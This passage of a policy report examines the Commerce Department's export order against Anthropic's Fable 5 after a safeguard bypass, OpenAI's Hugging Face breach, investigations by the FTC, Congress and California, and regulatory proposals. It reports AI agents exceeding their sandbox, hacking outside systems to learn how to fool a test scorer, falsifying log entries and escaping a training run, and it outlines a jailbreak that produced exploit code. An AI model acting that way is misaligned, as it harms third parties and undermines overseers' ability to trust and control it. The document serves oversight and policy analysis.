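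Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards, and their report reached senior officials. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

The account of what happened next comes largely from unnamed officials. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites two administration officials and a senior White House official who told Politico that the government spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei spoke to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. One official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another, quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered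 export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

Anthropic's public statements do not mention a request to withdraw the model. The company called the order a misunderstanding and wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have pleaded with Amodei for hours without giving his engineers a written description of the problem.

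Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Washington time. It reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply, and the company switched off both models for everyone that evening.

### How access to a model became an export

An export control prohibits people from sending particular goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American system for civilian products that also have military uses. It normally publishes a list of controlled items for exporters to check, but it can also notify one company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. This "is informed" letter takes effect without a public rule, which makes it a convenient way to stop one developer.

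If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, even though the technology hasn't left the country. Lutnick applied this idea to AI in his letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened the company with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it didn't comply.

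The government did not publish the letter, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the official record of federal rules, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Reporters obtained copies, which is how the legal basis became known. The law firm Mayer Brown identified two grounds in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*:

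- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The main legal difficulty is that users of Fable 5 never receive the model, because its weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that giving someone remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Members of Congress had proposed a Remote Access Security Act to let BIS control remote access, which suggests they thought BIS lacked that power.

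Commerce could answer that a model differs from an ordinary online program because it can write new technical material. If Fable 5 gives a foreign hacker working attack code, useful technical material has crossed the border even though the weights have not. That argument is reasonable, but it supports controlling dangerous answers much more than it supports banning foreign customers from using the model to translate a letter.

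The second ground has a similar problem, because the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the rule so broadly. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, an export-control expert said Commerce had never before used the 2018 power over emerging technologies.

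### Why Americans lost access too

The order technically left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Italy's order against ChatGPT was easier to apply because OpenAI could block users by their approximate location. The American order depended on users' nationality, which location does not reveal. An American on holiday in Rome could lawfully have used Fable 5, but an Italian student in Chicago could not. American export rules also treat permanent residents differently from other foreigners, so even a passport check would have misclassified some users.

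Business customers made the task harder. Many send requests to the model through their own software, and a single account may serve thousands of employees of different nationalities. Automated agents may also pass requests to the model without identifying the person who started the job. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that they might have to trace all these connections. The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to repair the safeguards.

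With several months' notice, Anthropic could probably have built a nationality check for at least some customers. It had one evening, so a shutdown was the only safe way to comply. Transformer thought officials knew this and had wanted to block the model for everyone. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. These comments support Transformer's view, because blocking only foreigners would not have protected government computers from American criminals.

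### What the government knew

Reuters and Bloomberg both saw Lutnick's letter, but their accounts of his reasons seem to conflict. Reuters reported that he cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Lutnick probably stated the risk that the regulation requires but gave no facts to support it, which would also fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no details.

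The most detailed public account of the bypass comes from Anthropic. Amazon's researchers used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and did not mention the exploit code.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. If these results are right, an attacker could already get the help shown in Amazon's examples from other models.

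Anthropic's comparison is limited to the examples in Amazon's report, and officials may have feared that the same technique would unlock harder tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic denied that the technique exposed any such ability. We Got This Covered, an entertainment news site, reported that an unnamed White House official claimed the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. Even if it had, the NSA may have confirmed only that the bypass worked. Anthropic did not dispute that, but disagreed with officials about how much the bypass mattered.

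Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. By 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, and the number later passed 100. Some signatories probably wanted to use the models themselves, but they also understood better than most people what defenders had lost.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

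Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when the model could return. They also asked whether Lutnick had skipped the public notice that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. A statute on suspension orders would normally settle most of these matters in advance.

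One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Such cases are difficult because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic chose to negotiate, as OpenAI had in Italy.

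The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to work with it again. Fable 5 stayed offline, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so the less restricted model came back first. This makes sense if the government was most worried about unknown users, since it could vet each organisation that received Mythos 5.

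Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to refuse some safe requests, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It considered Amazon's bypass a minor intrusion into this safety margin.

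The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards, whose weakness had prompted the department's order. But this account comes from Anthropic, which was in a dispute and had reason to quote the most favourable part of CAISI's judgement.

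Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. He cited a new BIS evaluation of the diversion risk and Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the exact terms remain secret. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

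These conditions went well beyond the bypass. Anthropic announced that it would give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, set aside computing power for government research, and quickly share information about serious bypasses. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations even though it no longer needed an export licence. Officials thus gained a continuing say over Anthropic's releases that no longer depended on the order.

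### Safety or retaliation

The government and Anthropic had been in open conflict for months. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with speech and retaliation claims that raise separate constitutional questions.

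This history makes it reasonable to suspect the order's motive, but it doesn't prove that officials invented the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress on the record that national security concerns prompted the restrictions, according to MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. The government also worried about OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

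OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after its model had reached the public. Officials would attribute this difference to Anthropic's refusal to cooperate. A critic would reply that OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a rival's product, so its cooperation was hardly voluntary. OpenAI complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

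Nobody outside the government can determine the officials' motive without the evidence they had on 12 June. Publishing their reasons would have helped the administration as well as Anthropic, because outsiders cannot easily tell an honest safety decision from a vindictive one without an explanation.

### A necessary stop or an arbitrary one

The best case for the order starts from the uncertainty officials faced. A credible company had reported a bypass in a model with the same underlying abilities as Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic would not withdraw the model, and hackers could exploit any serious flaw long before an agency finished a full investigation. The government had no power designed specifically for suspending the release. On this view, it used the quickest tool available, and the country lost eighteen days of access to one product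 in exchange for better safeguards.

Critics can oppose the order without claiming that the model was harmless. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over bypasses this narrow "would essentially halt all new model deployments", because every developer's safeguards have similar gaps. Commerce published no test that Fable 5 had failed or threshold it had crossed, and Anthropic got no formal hearing. Less capable models that could do the same things stayed on sale, so the order cannot have removed the demonstrated capability from the market.

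The objection to the method seems stronger than the defence of it. Officials had some reason to act quickly on 12 June, when they could not yet know whether the bypass extended to harder tasks. But the order was much broader than the danger required. Fable 5 already sent risky requests to Opus 4.8, so the government could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests there for a few days while both sides examined the report. Most customers would have kept the rest of the service. An eighteen-day ban without a public explanation is also hard to defend, because urgency becomes a weaker excuse every day.

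A published standard for bypasses would have given the two sides something specific to argue about. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A developer shouldn't grade its own model when a release is at stake, but an outside tester could use the same four measures.

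The order also harmed people outside Anthropic. Cyber-defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and customers had no part in the negotiations that decided when their service would return. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that both foreign economies and American AI companies would suffer if America "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Chinese developers offer capable models with published weights, which American officials cannot switch off. A foreign company that moves to one of these models loses whatever safeguards and monitoring the American developer provided.

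The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the administration first set out a clear process through executive action, but argues that only legislation would last, because a later president can undo an executive measure. The FRONTIER Act, a bill written after these events, contains an exclusivity clause that addresses the government's use of substitute powers.

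### Cooperation as the test

The administration has not treated the June order as a one-off emergency. In an October interview, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force, promised to use export controls and other executive powers to restrain AI companies that do not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that he also ruled out Anthropic's return to work for the Pentagon.

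Michael's threat concerns how a company behaves towards officials, not how dangerous its model is. A developer with an entirely safe model might refuse a government request because the request is unwise or unlawful, while a developer that complies might have a dangerous model. If officials judge companies by their cooperation, companies have a strong reason to please them on unrelated matters, including the military uses that started Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

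### An export letter and the disputed bypass

In the hypothetical case, the outside tester would not need a formal complaints procedure. Amazon's report led to an order within days, although a small testing company might have more trouble getting a cabinet secretary's attention. If the developer had joined the voluntary framework, officials might already have access to the model, but the classified tests would cover hacking, not the biology concerns in the tester's report.

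Commerce could easily act within three days. It might have a better legal ground than it had against Fable 5, because export regulations separately allow BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of use in biological weapons. The government would still have to persuade a court that answering questions over the internet is an export, but the order could take effect before the court decided.

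The letter would bar only foreign persons from access. Fable 5 went offline for Americans because Anthropic could not separate them from other users in one evening. A developer that had learned from the episode might prepare a nationality check and release the model to verified Americans on the third day while fully complying with the order. An American who wanted to make a biological weapon could then use the bypass. If the developer planned to publish the weights, it could also argue that export regulations generally exempt software that anyone may freely obtain.

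If the developer stopped the release altogether, the length of the delay would depend on negotiations with the commerce secretary. No rule would require him to lift the order once the developer fixed the bypass or further tests showed that the tester was wrong. The developer might have to promise the government early access to its next models to get this one released, even if the bypass had never been dangerous.

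## Investigations of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

Less than two weeks after the Commerce Department let Fable 5 return, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. A federal agency, a Senate subcommittee and California's attorney general opened inquiries. No American authority is known to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything, and the company itself chose to make all the known halts to its work.

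### What OpenAI knew, and when

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents taking a test of hacking ability got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and took credentials, private code and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public.

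The company had missed several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised against stopping it. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI paused the tests, repaired the service and resumed on 7 July, although the leaders handling the problem had not understood the significance of the messages. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

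Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, OpenAI received an alert about an attack by agents on its own systems. The alert led OpenAI to connect the two events on 20 July, and it told the public on 21 July.

### Six days on the premises

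OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had no legal power and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

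OpenAI emphasises in its technical report that the agents were trying to find the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This difference affects what OpenAI would have to fix before it resumed testing, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents from trying to deceive the scorer.

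OpenAI set the terms of the visit. The researchers spent six days on its premises and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's response or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the visit's terms, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The researchers wrote that the redactions had not affected anything important to their conclusions, except where noted.

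The records were also too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the three could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified entries, on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. A supervisor would face the same difficulty, because its main evidence about what happened during a test is likely to be the developer's logs.

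The report is still the most detailed outside account of the incident, and OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing it. But the researchers could not demand documents, question the company's decision to continue testing, or prevent the company from restarting the tests. The Decoder reported that, after the breach, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and allow independent investigations of the most serious ones.

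### Subpoenas from the FTC

The FTC can compel evidence. A senior official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later, it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and planned to send demands to other organisations.

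Such a demand can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The agency could obtain material that Wijk and colleagues could not, including the messages in which OpenAI's staff decided to let the test continue. It normally keeps this material confidential while it investigates, so the public may learn nothing for a long time. As of early December, the FTC was not known to have brought a case against either company over these incidents.

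A deception case over broken safety promises would fit the July breach poorly, because the model responsible was not on sale and the immediate victim was another company. The FTC could also argue that testing dangerous agents carelessly is an unfair practice. It would then have to show that the testing caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that no benefit outweighed it.

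### Questions from lawmakers

Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. His letter contained 16 questions and a request for documents by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw signs of trouble, and asked for every earlier case in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

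These questions are better than the ones the outside researchers were allowed to pursue. Hawley complained that the researchers could not query the internal model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) adds that the researchers' report did not establish when OpenAI first knew of the unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's own report partly answers that question, but nobody outside the company has published a check of its answer.

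Hawley's letter was a request. Senate committees can issue subpoenas, but enforcing one against an unwilling company can take months. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that OpenAI would comply, because it had already delayed its answers to House members. Those members had asked for internal incident logs by 24 August and received only some, a week late. Greg Casar, a Democrat, told Altman that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for publishing the evidence. Another Democrat, Pat Ryan, said OpenAI had refused to answer the members' questions about similar incidents, according to Fortune (2026).

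Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. In response, OpenAI referred the senators to the report it had published, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. None of these lawmakers could suspend a test or a release. Congress would have to pass a law, such as the bill Senator Bernie Sanders announced that week to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

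In Australia, a parliamentary hearing dealt with a separate breach, of a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and documents, and Parliament can punish a refusal as contempt, but a summons is hard to enforce against executives in California. A committee can also question a company and recommend a law, but it can't order a foreign laboratory to stop a test.

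### California's lawsuit

In August, officials from 15 states had also begun with a letter, demanding information from OpenAI about the breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released", but the model never left the company.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it threatens a considerable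 number of people and that its dangers outweigh its social value.

His investigation has already produced information that OpenAI had not made public. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents when he sued. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but the fact that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of them is a strong argument for compulsory reporting. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face break-in.

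The state is seeking an order changing how OpenAI works, restitution, surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI companies that Bonta named would owe $400,000 between them, which would do little to deter a frontier developer. A court could also count misleading statements to customers as violations, which could make the total much higher.

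The injunction is therefore the important part of the suit. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. In principle, a judge could also order the company to stop a certain kind of testing until it had done so. To get an injunction, California must show that the misconduct is likely to continue or recur, so a later episode in the complaint may be especially important. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

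OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company also argued that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations during tests, which is a reason to investigate Anthropic as well, but does not answer the specific allegations about OpenAI's alerts, decisions and public statements.

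The case could take years. California's best-known nuisance suit, against makers of lead paint, began in 2000 and ended in a settlement in 2019. A preliminary injunction would be quicker. In 2020, about three months after the state sued Uber and Lyft, a judge in the same San Francisco court ordered them to treat their drivers as employees, but an appeal court put the order on hold before it took effect. Neither case suggests that ordinary litigation can keep up with the release of frontier models. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of Bonta's claims.

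### The pauses OpenAI chose

OpenAI acted much faster than any of these authorities. It began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July, within hours of its own alert. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the internal model and its derivatives. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it was preparing for deployment. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

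The escape on 20 September came about three weeks after that run restarted. Within days, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

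OpenAI took all these decisions itself, and no outside body had to agree that the work was safe before it restarted. Its stated test for resuming in September was its own confidence, and it published no measure that an outsider could apply. OpenAI also ran and judged the more specific test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the July breach (OpenAI, 2026), and the security company CrowdStrike checked some of the findings. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine the repairs.

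### Officials who learn late and cannot halt

Officials depended on OpenAI to discover what its agents had done. The European Commission heard about the July breach before the public did, but nearly two months after OpenAI's team first saw agents on the internet without permission. A reporting deadline that runs from when senior managers recognise a serious incident would have changed little. Requiring a report whenever a developer finds that an agent has left its test environment, even if no outsider has yet been harmed, would help more. That would produce many minor reports, and the supervisor would need enough staff to sort them.

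The EU's AI Act requires only that serious incidents be reported "without undue delay". Fortune gives the Act's deadlines as 15 days in general and two days for the most severe cases, but those fixed periods come from the voluntary code of practice. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked, but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. The reporting duty also may not cover the unreleased model behind most of the July attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

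Even an official who had learned of the danger in June would have had trouble stopping it. The FTC can compel evidence, but it has no statutory safety standard for frontier models and cannot suspend one on safety grounds. If it found that a new model was dangerous, it would have to persuade another authority to act, using material that the FTC normally keeps confidential. Bonta can investigate but needs a court order to halt anything. The Commerce Department had just shown that it could shut down a model overnight, but its export powers do not give it a general right to inspect a developer's tests. The European Commission can both investigate a model and halt it, though perhaps not if the model is purely internal.

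An agency that could both investigate and halt a release could act on its own findings, but developers might share less with it, as some British experts feared if the AI Security Institute became a regulator. After July, that seems the smaller problem, because OpenAI's dealings with the House show that a company can withhold information even from people who have no power over it.

### Does OpenAI's restraint make an order unnecessary?

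OpenAI's record can support the opposite conclusion. The company stopped the tests within hours, delayed its most ambitious training and gave up a planned release, all without being ordered to. Its engineers could see the evidence directly and did not have to persuade a judge. A government that learned of the breach on 21 July and spent a month on hearings would have been slower and might have halted the wrong model. OpenAI also published embarrassing details that its critics then used against it, including the decision of 27 June.

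OpenAI's later pauses are good evidence that a developer can restrain itself after a public embarrassment, but weaker evidence that it will do so beforehand. The staff who let the test continue in June and the managers who resumed it in July had the same discretion, and they used it under ordinary commercial pressure with nobody watching. By September, OpenAI faced questions from Congress and at least 15 states, so it may have paused partly because it might otherwise be forced to. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example in favor of relying on voluntary restraint, because it appears to have happened before the model reached the public and at a real commercial cost. But a rival with a similar model was free to release it, and OpenAI remains free to change its mind.

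### Taking the disputed bypass to these investigators

In the hypothetical case, the outside tester has three days to stop a release that the developer considers safe. The FTC could open an investigation, but it would normally give the developer more than three days to answer a demand for documents. Hawley, by comparison, gave OpenAI about three weeks to respond.

The tester would have the best chance with Bonta. California's Unfair Competition Law also covers practices a company "proposes to engage" in, and a judge can hear a request for a temporary restraining order at about a day's notice. An order would normally last two or three weeks, until a fuller hearing. The state would not have to post a bond, so a developer that turned out to be right could not recover its losses from one.

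Bonta would first have to explain which law the release would break. California has no emergency shutdown order designed for AI, although there is a proposal for one. He might argue that the developer was about to advertise safeguards it knew did not work, or that the release would create a public nuisance. A careful judge could easily refuse to block the release, because the court would have only one disputed report, a rebuttal from the developer's specialists and no technical staff to test the model.

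## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have proposed

In June and July 2026, three leading developers published plans for a body with the technical staff to test frontier models. Courts and consumer agencies lack such staff. The developers disagree about what should happen when a model does badly in testing. OpenAI would let the developer decide whether to release it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would start with voluntary reviews by a body that the industry pays for, and later require models to pass before they could enter the American market. In the autumn, Anthropic turned its plan into a draft bill that would give the government a narrower power than the original plan.

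### OpenAI's evaluator

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes strengthening CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would recommend fixes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

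CAISI would have to finish by a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline, even because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Fatima Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, wrote a commentary that borrows the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She argues that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. She also points out that the deadline weakens the requirement most when CAISI is busiest. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year, and she expects a shortage of specialists, whom developers can pay more, rather than of computing power.

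A deadline does protect developers from an agency that blocks a model by never answering, which is a real risk under China's filing rules. Khan's alternative is a time-limited extension, which seems better because it would give CAISI more time to finish without letting it delay the release indefinitely.

OpenAI's plan would still put some pressure on a developer. A published warning from CAISI could put off customers and would be awkward evidence in a later lawsuit. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation. But the blueprint's wording does not require a good result, so a developer whose system did terribly might still be able to sell to the government.

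The plan is also weak on models that developers use internally. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", but most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release. Periodic outside assessments would cover powerful internal models, though the assessors could not halt anything either.

### Anthropic's range of options

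Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. In an essay explaining it, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency laws had been right while the risks were unclear, but that AI now needed something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would have to test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Two days later, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline without any such procedure.

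The rules would apply to a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. This combines a test of the model with a test of the company, which is broadly in line with Ball and Ramakrishnan's critique of computing thresholds. The Next Web expects the rules to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta (*Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

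Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted an agency able to block a release "immediately, from Day 1". The framework is more tentative. Anthropic (2026) presents a range of options in it and suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter version. In the main option, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
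- The independent evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time with the model or enough access to it.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that a model, "as deployed", poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. For example, a developer that gave its evaluator only two days with one model could be barred from releasing the next.

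The comparison with aircraft implies a check before every release, but the framework does not clearly create one. Developers would engage an evaluator "regularly" and publish a general risk report every six months. The report on a new model would be due at release. The words "as deployed" also fit a model already in use better than one three days from release.

Anthropic proposes several safeguards against abuse. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing a remedy itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could get a provisional remedy, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could act only on the four grounds, not on its own view of a model's risk. That limit would have ruled out the Fable 5 order, since Anthropic's evaluators had made no finding that met those grounds. But it would also constrain an agency whose own scientists knew that an evaluator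 was wrong. They would have to challenge how the evaluation was done, for example by showing that the evaluator had too little access.

A lot therefore depends on who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic recognises that developers might shop around for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the top-rated ones in high-stakes cases. Lawmakers should probably require random assignment for any evaluation that could stop a release, because that is when a developer has most to gain from a lenient evaluator.

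### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The FAA has both of the powers over aircraft that Amodei wants a regulator to have over AI. Airlines can't fly a new design until the agency certifies it, and the agency can ground a certified aircraft by emergency order. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 and grounded it only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

After the first crash, off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to the suspected fault and let the aircraft keep flying. That December, the agency's analysts estimated that without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The second crash came in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft within two days, but the FAA said on 12 March that it had found no basis for ordering the same. The FAA grounded the aircraft the next day, in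 a decision announced by President Trump, after evidence from the wreckage and better satellite data showed similarities between the two flights.

The American order barred American airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and foreign airlines from flying it in the United States. Other countries had to issue their own orders. The FAA knew more about the aircraft than any other regulator, but it was among the last to act, partly because it wanted evidence that the crashes had a common cause. The regulators that acted first considered two similar crashes of a new model within five months to be enough evidence. If an AI law copied the FAA's powers without specifying how much evidence is needed to use them, a cautious official could wait for proof before acting.

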